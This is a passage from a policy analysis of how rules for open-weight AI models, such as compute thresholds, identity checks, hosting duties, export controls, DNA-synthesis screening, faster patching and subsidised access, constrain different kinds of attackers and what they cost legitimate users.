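Unlike the American framework, these rules require testing of the open models for which testing matters most, though the threshold only roughly identifies them. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters at a time, so its developer would reach 10^25 operations after about 42 trillion tokens, and the Chinese draft's 10^26 after about 420 trillion. However, its hacking skills came from extra training that left the base model unchanged, and counting operations can almost entirely miss that kind of jump. The Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, such as its capabilities, but only after somebody has noticed them.

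The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though for open weights this would only stop new downloads from official sites.

### Whom the measures bind

Most of these measures affect only some dangerous people. The table compares seven of them, including some that earlier writers proposed, and its ratings are judgements rather than measurements. "Insiders" covers both employees who can copy the weights and executives or officials who decide what the model does.

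| Measure | Lone attacker | Criminal group | State | Insiders | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld weights | Strong until a substitute appears | Moderate | Weak | None; adds to their power | Dependence on the developer |
| Identity checks | Strong | Moderate | Weak | None | Lost privacy; exclusion of some experts |
| Duties on hosting providers | Moderate | Weak | None | None | Monitoring and mistaken refusals |
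| Export controls | Almost none | Weak | Moderate for chips | None | Foreign users lose access |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Strong for known agents | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Small delays |
| Faster patching | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Staff time and interruptions |
| Subsidised access | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Some | Public or company money |

Withholding a model's weights mainly holds back lone attackers, since criminal groups and states have more ways to find a substitute. Insiders at the company that built the model lose nothing, and they gain power from having a capability no one else has. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but thinks restrictions may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated actors. It also says honest users would lose several things, including the ability to analyse confidential data on their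 own machines.

**Identity checks** let a developer limit a sensitive capability to approved users. They suit cases such as the toxin research Anthropic found on its servers, where filters were of little use. A loner is unlikely to have credentials from a security company or university. A criminal group can steal or buy them, and a state can set up a company or ask a real scientist for help, so the checks mostly delay these groups and leave a trail for investigators. They don't stop insiders, who have already passed them. They also disadvantage qualified people who are hard to verify, such as freelancers, volunteers who maintain free software and researchers in countries the developer doesn't serve. The June directive was the crudest version, with nationality as the only test.

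**Duties on hosting providers** would extend some of this control to published models. Many people use an open model without downloading it, because running it themselves would take a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company that runs the model for customers can see their requests and refuse some of them. A company that only rents out the server sees who is paying and for how long, but should not read what runs on it. Anyone who owns a suitable machine needs neither company, so the duties would catch careless and poor attackers more than organised ones. CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and hackers with that reach can presumably afford the hardware.

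Police can ask a company for a suspect's conversations with a hosted model, but if he ran an open model on his own computer, they have to find the computer first. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) notes that most documented criminal use has so far involved closed models, and urges the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open ones before that changes.

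**Export controls** work on things that customs officers can stop. Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because a published file can no longer be stopped. Chips are the obvious candidate. Restricting them would slow a rival state's training and limit how many copies of a model it could run, which would preserve a gap between states, but it would hardly affect a group that needs one server. The American controls have been leaky even against states. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. The department did not issue an interim rule against another route, renting restricted chips in data centres outside China, until 16 November. Controls on access to hosted models, such as those in June, take effect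 at once, but they affect a European bank as much as a spy.

**DNA-synthesis screening** checks orders for a material an attacker needs, so it works the same whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. It works best against someone without laboratory credentials who orders something on the screening list. A state can avoid it by making its own DNA. A scientist with a real job and a plausible order may also get through, which matters because insiders have caused harm in this field before. AI can also help people design proteins that differ from those on the list. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that existing screening software missed many such designs. After an update, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Screening burdens researchers much less than any of the restrictions on models, though it adds some delay and paperwork.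 But DNA suppliers that screen can lose customers to those that don't, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

**Faster patching** protects people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous. It closes the same flaw to a teenager, a gang and an intelligence service, though the intelligence service may know of other flaws. It does little to stop an employee who has a password, and nothing to stop disease. If an exploit takes an hour to build, a user who waits two days for a fix instead of 19 is exposed for about a tenth as long. The obstacle is labour, as it was with PHP, and a hospital that installs every update on the first day will sometimes break a machine it needs. Governments could pay maintainers and test updates for small organisations, which would be worth the money even if AI stopped improving.

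**Subsidised access** is meant to bring weak defenders up to the level of the attackers they face. Anthropic's $100 million in credits, Z.ai's free scans and the House chairs' proposal to share computing power have similar aims, although the last is for developers. The sums are small. If 200,000 organisations split $100 million equally, each would get $500, half of what Epoch spent on one attempt to break into Firefox. Money for computing is also useless to an organisation with nobody to read the results, so a regional service that finds and fixes flaws for fifty hospitals would probably help more than giving each hospital a subscription. Wider access also slightly limits insiders' advantage, which is why Forethought wanted developers to share powerful capabilities with independent institutions.
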